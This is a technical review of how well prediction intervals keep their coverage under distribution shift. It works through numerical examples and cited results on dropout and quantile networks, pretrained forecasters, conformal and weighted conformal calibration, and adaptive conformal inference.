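A trend changes the errors gradually. In the earlier calculation for normal errors, if the true values drift away from a model's predictions by a tenth of the errors' standard deviation each month, its 95% interval covers 92% of values after five months, 83% after ten and 48% after twenty.

A season repeats, so it isn't necessarily a shift. Suppose errors in forecasts of electricity demand are twice as large by day as by night. If day and night are equally long, a constant-width interval that covers 90% of values overall covers about 99% at night and 81% by day. Average coverage stays at 90% as long as this daily pattern repeats. A season is a shift when the source data lack it, as when a model is trained on data from spring to autumn and then used in winter.

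Some abrupt changes are also predictable. Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, give the example of electricity demand, which follows different patterns by day and night, and on weekdays and weekends. A model can learn to expect such changes from past examples, but the training data contain no recent precedent for the first months of a pandemic.

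### Shift or ordinary dependence?

Forecast errors tend to come in runs, even when the process hasn't changed. This dependence makes coverage over a short period more variable, but it doesn't lower the long-run average coverage of an interval that is wide enough.

If misses were independent, the measured coverage of a correct 90% interval over 100 forecasts would have a standard deviation of three percentage points. If the correlation between misses is instead 0.8 for neighbouring forecasts, 0.64 for forecasts two steps apart, and so on, the standard deviation rises to about nine points, and measured coverage of 80% would not be unusual. Low coverage is better evidence of a shift if it lasts much longer than a typical run of misses.

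Testing on later data does not prove that a shift occurred. Blørstad and colleagues regard their two time series as shifted only because of their temporal structure. One contains ten years of daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne. The network trains on the first eight years, which include every season several times, so the last two may not differ much from them. Low coverage in such a test could come from a shift, a run of dependent errors or overfitting.

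### Errors grow with the forecast horizon

The forecast horizon is the number of steps between the last observation and the value to predict. In a random walk, every step adds an independent shock with variance σ², so the error variance at horizon h is hσ². If only a fraction φ of each shock's effect survives from one step to the next, the variance is

σ²(1 − φ²ʰ)/(1 − φ²),

which levels off at long horizons. The table shows the coverage of a 95% interval that has the right width for one step ahead and keeps that width at every horizon.

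| Steps ahead | Random walk | Shocks that fade (φ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 83% | 87% |
| 5 | 62% | 79% |
| 10 | 46% | 76% |
| 96 | 16% | 76% |

This loss of coverage involves no shift. A forecaster avoids it by widening its intervals with the horizon.

Blørstad and colleagues use simulation to widen the intervals at later steps. Their networks predict one step, add random noise to the prediction and use the result as an input for the next step, up to five steps ahead. They repeat this to get 2,000 sample paths, whose spread includes the uncertainty from every earlier step. If the networks fed back only their mean predictions, the intervals would leave out the accumulated noise. Other networks predict all the steps at once and learn a separate width for each. Both methods use source data to set how much the intervals widen, so the widths can be wrong if shocks later become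 larger or last longer.

### Twelve forecasting datasets

*Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model* (Huang and Qiu, 2025) mainly proposes a way to correct intervals during use, but its appendix also tests uncorrected dropout and quantile intervals. Huang and Qiu used three recent networks, iTransformer, Leddam and SOFTS, to predict the next 96 steps from the previous 96. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

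The dropout intervals came from running each network 100 times with a dropout rate of 0.3 and taking the 5% and 95% quantiles of its outputs as bounds. For quantile regression, the networks had two added linear layers to predict the 5% and 95% quantiles and were trained with the pinball loss.

The table gives their results in percent, averaged over the three designs. The worst step is the forecast horizon with the lowest coverage, not a date. The worst variable is the series with the lowest coverage, such as one road sensor.

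| Data | Dropout | Quantile network | Quantile network, worst step | Quantile network, worst variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather station | 24 | 77 | 72 | 63 |
| Electricity use | 32 | 87 | 86 | 73 |
| Solar power | 50 | 89 | 75 | 86 |
| Road occupancy | 53 | 88 | 86 | 67 |
| Electricity transformers (four datasets) | 27 | 85 | 82 | 80 |
| Californian road traffic (four datasets) | 36 | 83 | 81 | 47 |

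Dropout covered 34% of values on average across the 12 datasets, but its bounds leave out the noise. That omission alone would give 34% coverage without any shift if the errors were normal and the noise was about 3.6 times as large as a correctly estimated model uncertainty. The dropout results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of time.

The quantile networks are a better test because they do model noise. Their coverage averaged 84% across the 36 combinations of network and dataset, ranging from 76% to 90%. But coverage was much lower at some steps and for some variables. On the solar data, SOFTS covered 88.5% of values overall but only 72% at its worst step, where it missed almost three times as often as intended. On one of the traffic datasets, iTransformer covered 87.5% overall but only 6.5% for its worst variable.

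Huang and Qiu conclude that time series often undergo distribution shift, and that the amount may vary between variables. They measured coverage on the test data but not the shift itself, and they don't report the raw quantile intervals' coverage on unshifted data for comparison.

Another of their results suggests that much of the shortfall existed before the test period. When they adjusted quantile intervals with CQR on validation data, average coverage was 89% instead of 84%, though it ranged from 86% to 96% across datasets. On the weather data it was 88% instead of 77%. The validation data predate the test period, so this correction could not have accounted for changes that happened only later. If the quantile networks were the same in both experiments, the raw intervals were probably already too narrow on the validation data. Overfitting or a change between the training and validation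 periods could explain this.

The solar result is also hard to attribute to shift, because Huang and Qiu suggest that the solar data may have relatively little of it. If so, the low coverage at the worst step comes mainly from the network learning that horizon poorly. They don't report which step this was, so the result doesn't show that coverage falls steadily with the horizon.

### Covering all 50 days of a forecast

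The 13% figure comes from forecasts of daily Covid-19 cases in UK regions. Pang and Margellos (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*, used 100 days of cases to predict the next 50. They counted a forecast as covered only if all 50 true values fell inside their intervals. By this measure, their Monte Carlo dropout intervals had 12.8% coverage, against a target of 85%.

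This joint coverage can be far lower than coverage for individual days. If errors on different days were independent, intervals that covered 85% of days would contain all 50 values only 0.03% of the time, and a joint coverage of 12.8% would correspond to 96% coverage per day. Errors during an epidemic are strongly dependent, so daily coverage was probably below 96%, but the joint figure alone is consistent with daily coverage anywhere from 13% to 98%.

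The widths are clearer evidence that the dropout intervals were too narrow. Conformal intervals that Pang and Margellos designed for joint coverage contained all 50 values 86% of the time, and their total width was 14 times that of the dropout intervals. If errors are normal, intervals that cover all 50 days 85% of the time need to be at most about twice as wide as intervals that cover a single day 85% of the time. Requiring joint coverage therefore explains a factor of about two and leaves a factor of about seven unexplained.

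A missing noise term could explain much of the rest. Pang and Margellos don't say whether their dropout intervals included noise, but their simulations of moving particles suggest they didn't. When the noise in the simulation rose fivefold, the total area of the dropout regions stayed at 1.8, while their joint coverage fell from 88% to 34%. The total area of the conformal regions grew from 0.59 to 3.85, and dropout regions with a learned noise term should have grown too.

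The Covid experiment can't show how well intervals from a network trained before a disruption cover the data once it begins, because the training and test sets span the same dates. The sets contain different series, but every series runs from mid-September 2020 to mid-February 2021. The network therefore learned from the same winter wave it had to predict, whereas a real forecaster in late December 2020 would have had no data from January.

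### A sensor's first winter

The air-quality data from Lawal and colleagues allow a comparison before and after conditions changed. Their model, which stayed the same throughout, estimates the current carbon monoxide level rather than forecasting a future one. They compared its intervals with a certified reference analyser for 2,573 hours from December 2004 onwards.

On held-out hours from before December, the four plotted methods covered 93% to 97% of values, close to the nominal 95%. From December to March, the deep ensemble covered 77% to 84% each month, and a Gaussian process covered 69% to 74%.

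Correlation between misses in neighbouring hours is unlikely to explain such a long shortfall. With about 620 usable hours a month and a correlation of 0.8, the monthly coverage of a correct 95% interval would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. The ensemble's coverage was 11 to 18 points too low for four months in a row.

However, the comparison with earlier hours may overstate the change. Lawal and colleagues chose the held-out hours at random, so most of them came right before or after an hour in the training set. Such hours are easier to predict, as were the rows from familiar engines. Holding out whole weeks would have given a fairer baseline.

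Coverage dropped soon after the model went into use and then stayed low. If steady ageing of the sensor were the main cause, coverage should have declined gradually, as in the trend example. Lawal and colleagues attribute the timing to the change of season. The source data began in March 2004, however, so the model had been trained on some March conditions. If the season were the only cause, coverage should have at least partly recovered by March 2005, but it was still no higher than 84%. Ageing or another lasting change may also have contributed. These monthly figures all come from one sensor, one winter and one training run.

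### Pretrained forecasters

A pretrained forecaster learns from a large collection of time series and then predicts new ones from their recent history, without further training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes how several of these models represent uncertainty. Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos-Bolt predict a fixed set of quantiles directly. The original Chronos divided the possible values into bins and predicted a probability for each bin.

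Such a model can use the recent history to follow a new level or a change in volatility without retraining. But it learned how to turn that history into an interval during pretraining. If a series behaves unlike anything in the pretraining data, directly predicted quantiles can be too close together, as they can be in a smaller quantile network.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares 14 pretrained models. In one example, nominal 90% intervals covered 77% of values over all test windows. Relabelling the predicted quantiles according to how often true values fell below them raised coverage to 91%. Calibration also varied across forecast horizons, and coverage varied with the size of the predicted value even where average coverage looked good.

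Chronos-2, a newer model in the Chronos family, had the best interval calibration in almost every comparison with other pretrained forecasters (*Chronos-2*, 2026). The comparisons covered 90%, 95% and 98% intervals on three benchmarks. The calibration measure is the absolute gap between nominal and actual coverage, so it doesn't show whether the intervals were too narrow or too wide.

Averaging over many series can also hide the effect of a disruption. If coverage fell from 90% to 45% on a tenth of the series and stayed at 90% on the rest, the average would still be about 86%. Testing pretrained models on past events is also difficult, because a model released in 2025 or 2026 may have trained on data from the pandemic or the 2021–22 energy crisis. A fair test needs a disruption that is absent from the model's pretraining data.

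*Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) tests Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai in a way that follows a series more closely, with a new forecast at every step of the test period. It also keeps the errors at each horizon separate, because their size may change differently over time. After a sudden break, for example, the first one-step error is known at the next observation, but the error of a 96-step forecast made at the same moment is not known until 95 steps after that.

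## Does calibrating on data from before the change restore coverage?

Calibration before deployment can bring intervals to their nominal coverage on data from before the change, but it does not generally preserve that coverage afterward. If only the mix of inputs has changed, weighting the calibration points can restore coverage, provided the earlier data contain enough points like the new ones. If they contain too few, the weighted method returns an infinite interval.

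### What source errors can correct

Conformal calibration is a general repair for poor intervals when all the data come from one distribution, as Dewolf and colleagues illustrate. A wrong scale shows up in the errors on the source data, so calibration can measure and correct it. The October 2026 engineering benchmark also measured how much of this repair remains after a shift. The table gives average coverage over its seven datasets, in percent, for nominal 95% intervals.

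| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst subgroup | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 96 | 89 | 79 | 48 |
| Quantile trees, uncalibrated | 81 | 81 | 72 | 48 |
| CQR on quantile trees | 96 | 91 | 83 | 56 |
| Gaussian process, uncalibrated | 93 | 87 | 79 | 70 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96 | 94 | 90 | 75 |

Calibrating the quantile trees raised coverage by 15 percentage points without a shift, 10 under the mild shift and 8 under the severe one. The errors had grown too large for the correction to cover fully under either shift.

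On the heating data, split conformal intervals covered 3% of the severely shifted points and CQR intervals covered 4%. The underlying tree models had been accurate on the source buildings, so the correction was small and could not make up for the trees' inability to extrapolate a trend. Lawal and colleagues point out that calibration adjusted misplaced intervals by an amount learned from data on which the intervals had been well placed.

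Calibration worked in some cases. For the air-quality sensor, CQR covered 86% to 93% of values in each month from December to March, while the uncalibrated deep ensemble covered 77% to 84%.

None of the conformal methods in this benchmark uses a neural network. The closest evidence for networks comes from the image benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues. They calibrated every method to exactly 90% coverage on source images but found coverage as low as 50% on target images.

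CQR also adjusts its intervals by the same amount at every input. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a quantile model always returns a band of ±1.645, the right width for 90% coverage. For nine tenths of the source data, the band is centred correctly. For the other tenth, which the model has learned poorly, the band is 1.645 too low and covers only 50%. CQR extends the band by about 0.2 at each end. Average coverage on the source data rises to 90%, with 93.5% where the model is good and 58% where it is poor. If the target data all resemble the poorly learned tenth, coverage is 58%.

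*Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Rossellini, Barber and Willett, 2024) varies the correction with the input. The method trains the quantile model repeatedly, for example on bootstrap samples, and widens the band more where the resulting quantiles disagree more. Earlier variants scaled the correction by the width of the band, which reflects noise that the band already includes. The newer method has the same guarantee as CQR, so it still needs exchangeable data, and after a shift its correction grows only if the quantiles disagree more than before.

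### Weighted conformal prediction

In the example above, a correction of about 1.28 would have given 90% coverage on the poorly learned tenth. CQR could have found it by calibrating on that tenth alone. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, generalise this idea by giving each calibration point a weight equal to the density ratio

w(x) = (density of x in the target data) / (density of x in the source data).

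In the opening example, hot hours rose from 20% to 80% of the power plant's operation, so a hot hour has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a cool hour has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

To see why these are the right weights, imagine having n calibration points and one target point without knowing which is the target point. Under a covariate shift, outputs depend on inputs in the same way for all of them, so only the inputs give a clue. The likelihood that point i came from the target distribution and the rest from the source distribution is proportional to

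p_target(xᵢ) × (product of p_source(xⱼ) over all the other points).

Dividing by the product of p_source over all n + 1 points leaves w(xᵢ), so the probability that point i is the target point is w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all n + 1 weights. Without a shift, every weight is 1 and every probability is 1/(n + 1), which gives the ranking argument behind ordinary conformal prediction.

The score of the target point is thus at or below the weighted (1 − α)-quantile of all n + 1 scores with probability at least 1 − α. Its own score is unknown until the true value arrives, so the method assumes the worst:

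1. Give each calibration score the weight of its input, and add one infinite score with the weight of the new input.
2. Sort the scores and add up their weights from the smallest score upwards.
3. Stop when the sum reaches a share 1 − α of the total weight. The score at that point is q, which sets the interval as in split conformal prediction or CQR.

If the calibration points hold less than a share 1 − α of the total weight, the sum reaches the required level only at the infinite score, and the interval is infinite. This happens when

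w(x) > α/(1 − α) × (sum of the calibration weights).

At a 95% level, the limit is one nineteenth of the sum of the calibration weights. Suppose the power plant has 100 calibration hours, 80 cool and 20 hot. Their weights add up to 80 × 0.25 + 20 × 4 = 100, so the limit is 5.3. A new hot hour has a weight of 4, so it gets a finite interval, but q must be at least the largest of the 20 hot-hour errors. With 40 cool and 10 hot hours, the sum is 50 and the limit is 2.6. Every new hot hour is then over the limit, so 80% of the target data gets an infinite interval.

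With plenty of calibration data, weighting restores average coverage. In the opening example, the shift lowered coverage from 95% to 87.5%. If the interval has a constant width and the errors are normal within each group, weighting makes the interval about 30% wider and brings average coverage back to 95%. Coverage still differs between groups, at about 94% for hot hours and almost 100% for cool ones.

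### Estimating the weights

Users rarely know the density ratio, but they can estimate it from target inputs without labels. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier assigns probability p to an input being a target input, that input's weight is p/(1 − p). The numbers of source and target inputs in the classifier's training data scale every weight by the same constant, which cancels. *KMM-CP* (2026) instead uses kernel mean matching, which chooses weights that make the source inputs resemble the target inputs on average. Like the original theory, it assumes that target inputs occur only where source inputs can also occur.

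Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method with a linear regression model on measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, repeating the experiment over 5,000 random splits of the data. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data. Ordinary 90% split conformal intervals covered 90.2% of values without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting the calibration data raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% with the exact density ratio and 91.0% with an estimated one.

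One of the classifiers used to estimate the weights, a random forest, sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of belonging to the target data, which makes the weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. Even so, the intervals based on the random forest varied more in length than those based on logistic regression, and some were much longer.

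### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make a calibration set behave like a smaller one. A common rule of thumb gives the effective sample size as

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the 100 power-plant hours, the effective number of points is 100² / (80 × 0.25² + 20 × 4²) = 10,000/325, or about 31. The quantile therefore varies about as much as it would with 31 equally weighted hours. At a 95% level, the standard deviation of coverage from one calibration set to another rises from about 2.2 percentage points to 3.8. In the wing-section test, coverage varied about as much with weighting as it did in an unweighted test that used only the effective number of points.

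The largest weight alone can overstate the loss. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the density ratio is about 21 for a rare group of inputs and 0.99 for all others. A guarantee based on the largest ratio effectively divides the size of the calibration set by 21. But the ratio must average 1 over the source data, so the rare group can make up only about one source point in 2,000, and the rule of thumb reduces the sample by less than a quarter.

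### Infinite intervals in practice

Lawal and colleagues estimated the weights with a classifier and applied them to CQR. Their method abstains when the interval is infinite. The table gives the effective sample size (ESS), the share of target points on which the method abstained, and the coverage of the finite intervals.

| Prediction | Mild: ESS | Mild: abstained | Mild: coverage | Severe: ESS | Severe: abstained | Severe: coverage |
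|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-plant output | 172 | 0% | 97% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Concrete strength | 38 | 26% | 95% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Heating load | 12 | 54% | 94% | 47 | 100% | – |
| Wear of ship turbines | 130 | 0% | 94% | 86 | 100% | – |
| Resistance of yacht hulls | 7 | 76% | 90% | 10 | 100% | – |
| Remaining life of engines | 203 | 1% | 96% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
| Carbon monoxide level | 125 | 0% | 97% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

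Under the mild shift, the method gave finite intervals for nearly every point on the four datasets with an effective sample size above 100. These intervals covered 94% to 97% of the true values, consistent with the theory behind weighting. On the other three datasets, the method gave no finite interval for a quarter to three quarters of the points.

The method abstained on those points mainly because too few calibration points resembled the target data, not because of errors in the estimated weights. A better classifier would not supply more such calibration points. Lawal and colleagues had created the mild shift with a known formula, so they could repeat the test with exact weights on six of the datasets. The method then abstained on 28% of points instead of 26%, and coverage was 94% instead of 95%.

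Under the severe shift, the method abstained on 85% of points on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolation datasets. The effective sample size predicts abstention poorly. On the concrete dataset, it rose from 38 under the mild shift to 60 under the severe one, yet abstention also rose, from 26% to 97%. The effective sample size is calculated only from the calibration weights, so it leaves out the new input's own weight, which becomes overwhelming under extrapolation.

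Under extrapolation, the exact density ratio is infinite at every target input, so with exact weights the method would abstain at all of them. It produced a few finite intervals only because the classifier gave some target inputs finite weights. On the concrete data, about eight intervals per run were finite, and these covered only 67% of the true values.

The guarantee can hold even when many of the finite intervals miss, because an infinite interval counts as a hit. For concrete, the method abstained on 97% of points and a third of the usable intervals missed, but counting the abstentions as hits gives an overall coverage of about 99%. Abstention also makes it harder to compare methods. Under the mild shift, weighted CQR covered 95% on average across six datasets and unweighted CQR covered 91%, but the 95% excludes the points on which the weighted method abstained, which may have been the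 hardest.

### Why weights on inputs cannot correct a conditional shift

If a sensor ages but the distribution of its readings stays the same, the density ratio is 1 everywhere, so weighted conformal prediction gives the same interval as the unweighted version. Even when the calibration inputs match the new inputs perfectly, the model's errors on the two sets may differ in size.

Where the weighted intervals were finite, they covered 97% of the points for the engines and 95% for the sensor. These are good results on two datasets, but the method does not guarantee them. Abstention is not a reliable warning here either, because it responds only to changes in the inputs.

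Barber and colleagues give a bound that holds for any kind of shift. The user fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration point in advance, for instance by its age, and the new point has a weight of 1. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ, with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Here dᵢ measures how much swapping calibration point i with the new point changes the joint distribution of all the scores, in total variation distance. If nothing has changed and the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is 0, so fixed weights don't lower the guaranteed coverage. The bound improves when points with a large dᵢ get a small weight.

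Suppose the data changed abruptly k observations ago, and each observation has 0.99 times the weight of the next one. Barber and colleagues show that the loss of coverage is at most 0.99ᵏ. Immediately after the change, this bound is 100 percentage points, so it guarantees no coverage. It falls to 37 points after 100 observations and 5 after 300.

Other weights would not help at that moment. If all the calibration data predate the change, every dᵢ can be close to 1, and the possible loss of coverage is then about equal to the calibration points' share of the total weight. The interval is finite only if that share is at least 1 − α, and a loss that large reduces the guaranteed coverage to about zero. With lower weights, the guarantee can stay above zero, but the interval is infinite.

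In a simulation by Barber and colleagues, the coefficients of a linear relation changed twice in 2,000 observations. They refitted the model and recalculated the intervals after every observation. Nominal 90% intervals covered 83.5% of outcomes with equal weights and 88.4% with weights that favoured recent data. The average width rose from 5.99 to 6.83. When the model fit also favoured recent data, coverage rose to 90.6% and the average width fell to 4.13. These improvements depend on having labelled data from after each change.

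### Calibrating by row or by engine

For the turbofan engines, calibrating on random rows instead of whole engines made both split conformal prediction and the other conformal methods perform worse. The table shows results without a shift, on engines the models had not trained on.

| Method | Coverage, by engine | Coverage, by row | Worst group, by engine | Worst group, by row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
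| Split conformal | 96% | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| CQR | 95% | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 91% | 91% | 80% |
| Weighted CQR | 95% | 94% | 86% | 81% |

Lawal and colleagues estimate that calibrating by row lowered coverage by two to six percentage points overall, and by up to 12 points in the worst band of remaining life. It also made the intervals 10% to 30% narrower, so a user comparing widths would have preferred the faulty calibration. The same mistake is possible whenever a dataset contains repeated measurements of one machine, patient or building.

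### Variance scaling and recalibration

Methods that predict a full distribution can also be corrected by variance scaling, which multiplies every predicted standard deviation by one factor, chosen so that the predicted standard deviations match the size of the errors on held-out source data. Unlike adding a constant to every interval, scaling widens an interval more where the predicted standard deviation is already larger.

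Suppose a model predicts a standard deviation of 1 on source data, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2. Adding a constant to the width of its 95% intervals or scaling them can give the right width on that data. After a shift, the predicted standard deviation rises to 3 and the actual one to 12. The uncorrected interval would then cover 38% of true values, the interval with the added constant 49%, and the scaled interval 67%. Scaling helps more because it widens the interval in proportion to the predicted standard deviation, which rose with the errors. The scaled interval is still too narrow because the predicted standard deviation only tripled while the actual one grew sixfold. The benchmark's deep ensemble would have a scaling factor close to one, so scaling would barely change its coverage.

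In *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) correct the quantile levels instead. If only 80% of held-out values fall below a model's 95th percentile, they relabel it as the 80th. They fit a curve to many such comparisons and use it to find which of the model's percentiles should become the new 95th. The curve is not allowed to fall, because at least as many values must lie below a higher percentile as below a lower one.

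With enough independent data from one distribution, this method gives correct average coverage at every level. It reduced the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight standard datasets, each split at random. But random splits contain no shift, and the curve describes only the model's errors on source data. Lawal and colleagues did not test the method under shift.

Intervals can also have good average calibration but useless widths. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) applied this recalibration to random uncertainty values for a model that locates objects in images. The result looked almost perfectly calibrated, although the values were unrelated to the actual errors. There is no reason to expect such intervals to widen on unfamiliar images.

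### Allowing for a shift of limited size

Another approach makes the interval wide enough in advance for every shift up to a chosen size. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe the size with two numbers. Every data point may move by a small distance, and a share ρ of the points may change in any way at all. They show that this limits the change in the scores in the same way, with each score moving by at most some amount ε apart from the share ρ. With a large calibration set, the safe value of q is

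(the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the source scores) + ε.

For normal errors with standard deviation σ and a 95% level, the cost in width is as follows.

| Allowed shift | Half-width | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96σ | – |
| Every score moves by up to σ | 2.96σ | 51% |
| 2% of points change arbitrarily | 2.17σ | 11% |
| 4% of points change arbitrarily | 2.58σ | 31% |
| Scores move by up to σ and 4% change arbitrarily | 3.58σ | 82% |
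| 5% of points change arbitrarily | Infinite | – |

If the mean of the errors then moves by one σ, the half-width of 2.96σ covers 97.5% of true values. Exactly 95% coverage would need 2.65σ, so the interval is only modestly wider than necessary when the user has judged the shift correctly. If no shift occurs, it is half as wide again as it needs to be. Smaller calibration sets require wider intervals. By the formula in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), using 100 calibration points raises the required quantile by about two more percentage points, so allowing 2% of points to change takes a half-width of about 2.6σ instead of 2.17σ.

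The user cannot determine from source data which ε and ρ to choose. An allowance of one σ would have been negligible for the benchmark's yacht hulls, where the typical error grew seventyfold. Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on image classification, so they measured the size of label sets, not the width of intervals.

Data from several sources can show what kinds of shift to expect. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, assume that the target data are an unknown mixture of the sources. They bound the loss of coverage by the sum of two terms, one for the change in the inputs and one for the change in the relation between input and output. Weighting reduces only the first term, so they train the model to reduce the second.

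On six regression datasets, the average gap between nominal and actual coverage, in either direction, fell to 3.2 percentage points, and the intervals were 37% narrower than those of a worst-case method. The method requires the target data to be a mixture of known sources, so it doesn't apply to a new operating regime unlike any of them.

### Calibrating on the new data instead

The guarantee requires calibration and target data to be exchangeable, but the training data can come from a different distribution. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron, 2026) studies a model trained on one distribution, then calibrated and tested on another. Coverage holds however biased the model is, but the bias makes the intervals wider.

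If the errors have shifted by 2σ, calibrating on absolute residuals gives a half-width of 3.64σ at the 95% level. Subtracting the average calibration residual from each residual removes the bias and brings the half-width back to about 1.96σ. With few calibration points, however, that average is noisy, and subtracting it can widen the intervals of an unbiased model. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues therefore use a score that measures errors from close to zero when the calibration residuals average about zero, and from their average when it is clearly different. In their experiments, this made intervals substantially narrower when the data shifted between training and calibration, and about as good as those from common scores when there was no shift.

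## Does recalibrating as outcomes arrive restore coverage?

Recalibrating after every outcome restores average coverage over a long run of forecasts, no matter how the data change, as long as the outcomes arrive. It doesn't guarantee coverage in any particular week, because the intervals widen only after they miss. If the new errors are far larger than any in the calibration data, the method may reach the target coverage by making most intervals infinitely wide.

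### Adaptive conformal inference

Split conformal prediction chooses one quantile of the calibration scores and keeps it. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, change the quantile after every outcome instead. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), replaces the fixed α with a working value α(t) and updates it by

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

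Here err(t) is 1 if the interval at time t missed the true value and 0 if it contained it, and γ is a positive step size. The interval at time t uses the 1 − α(t) quantile of the scores. A miss lowers α(t), so the next interval uses a higher quantile and is wider. A hit raises α(t) a little, so the next interval is slightly narrower. The interval is infinite if α(t) falls below zero and empty if α(t) rises above one.

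With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers the working α by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005. The table shows three misses in a row, assuming the calibration errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

| Forecast | Working α | Half-width | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.64σ | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 1.92σ | Miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | 2.58σ | Miss |
| 4 | −0.035 | Infinite | Hit |
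| 5 to 10 | −0.030 to −0.005 | Infinite | Hits |
| 11 | 0.000 | Largest calibration error | Hit or miss |

Three misses therefore lead to seven infinite intervals. Nine hits undo one miss, the same ratio of hits to misses as at 90% coverage, so the working α returns to 0.1 only after 27 hits.

### Why the long-run miss rate approaches α

The first step of the proof is to show that the working α always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each update changes it by less than γ. If it falls below zero, the next interval is infinite and must contain the true value, so the working α rises again. If it rises above one, the next interval is empty and must miss, so the working α falls.

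Now add up the first T updates. Each one starts where the last one ended, so all the intermediate values cancel and leave

α(T+1) − α(1) = γ(αT − number of misses).

Dividing by γT gives

miss rate − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT).

Because α(T+1) lies between −γ and 1 + γ, it follows that

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as T grows. The argument doesn't use probability, so it holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one an adversary chose to make the method fail.

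In the example, the bound after 1,000 forecasts is 0.95/50 = 0.019, so the miss rate lies between 8.1% and 11.9%. The same sum gives a tighter limit on undercoverage. Since α(T+1) is at least −0.05, misses can exceed the intended 100 by at most (0.1 + 0.05)/0.05 = 3, so coverage is at least 89.7%. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With that value, the general bound is 0.181, but misses can exceed 100 by at most 21, so coverage over the first 1,000 forecasts is at least 87.9%.

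These limits apply to stretches that begin with the first forecast, when the working α is 0.1. After a long period of small errors, the working α may be close to one, and many misses can then occur before the intervals become wide. A later stretch could therefore contain up to 22 extra misses with γ = 0.05, or up to 202 with γ = 0.005. With the smaller γ, the bound doesn't rule out missing every forecast in a stretch of 100.

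### What the guarantee leaves out

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the online guarantee as "weaker" than the usual conformal one because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. Huang and Qiu give the extreme example of a rule that returns an infinite interval 90% of the time and an empty one 10% of the time. This rule has exactly 90% coverage, but its intervals are useless.

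ACI can come close to that rule under extrapolation. If every new error is larger than every calibration error, every finite interval misses. This is plausible for the benchmark's yacht hulls, where the typical error grew seventyfold. Each miss pushes the working α below zero, and it takes about nine infinite intervals to bring it back. In the long run, nine intervals in ten are infinite and the tenth is finite and misses. Coverage is therefore 90%, even though a user could act only on the finite intervals. Adding the new errors to the calibration set would prevent this, and Gibbs and Candès recommend updating both the model and the scores with recent data.

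Coverage at a given moment depends on the step size γ. With a large γ, the intervals adapt quickly after a change, but their width also fluctuates when nothing has changed. The first two rows below assume the ideal case, in which the true miss rate changes by the same amount as the working α.

| | γ = 0.005 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts needed to halve a gap in coverage | about 140 | about 14 |
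| Standard deviation of true coverage with no shift | 1.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Misses in a row, starting from 0.1, before an infinite interval | 23 | 3 |

Gibbs and Candès also bound the typical gap between true and nominal coverage at a single moment, but only under a particular model in which the data-generating process has settled into a stable long-run pattern. The bound is useful only if the shifts are small. The γ that minimizes it grows with the square root of the average change from one step to the next, and a user would not know that average in advance.

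### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The update needs each outcome before the next forecast. In a forecast of the next 96 steps, however, the last outcome arrives 96 steps later. Huang and Qiu therefore use the most recent outcome available. They keep a separate adjustment a for each variable and each forecast horizon j, add it to both ends of the interval, and update it by

a(t+1) = a(t) + γ(miss(t − j) − α),

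where miss(t − j) is 1 if the forecast from j steps earlier missed and 0 otherwise. This changes the width directly instead of choosing a different quantile. If neither the errors nor their predicted quantiles exceed M, then after T steps

|coverage − (1 − α)| ≤ 2[(M + γ)/(γT) + (j + 1)/T].

Their proof doesn't account for the fact that the adjustment can keep drifting before outcomes arrive, but the bound is loose enough to hold anyway. The delay adds little to this long-run bound. With M = 2, T = 10,000 and their step size of 0.002, the bound is about 20 percentage points for a one-step forecast and 22 for a 96-step forecast.

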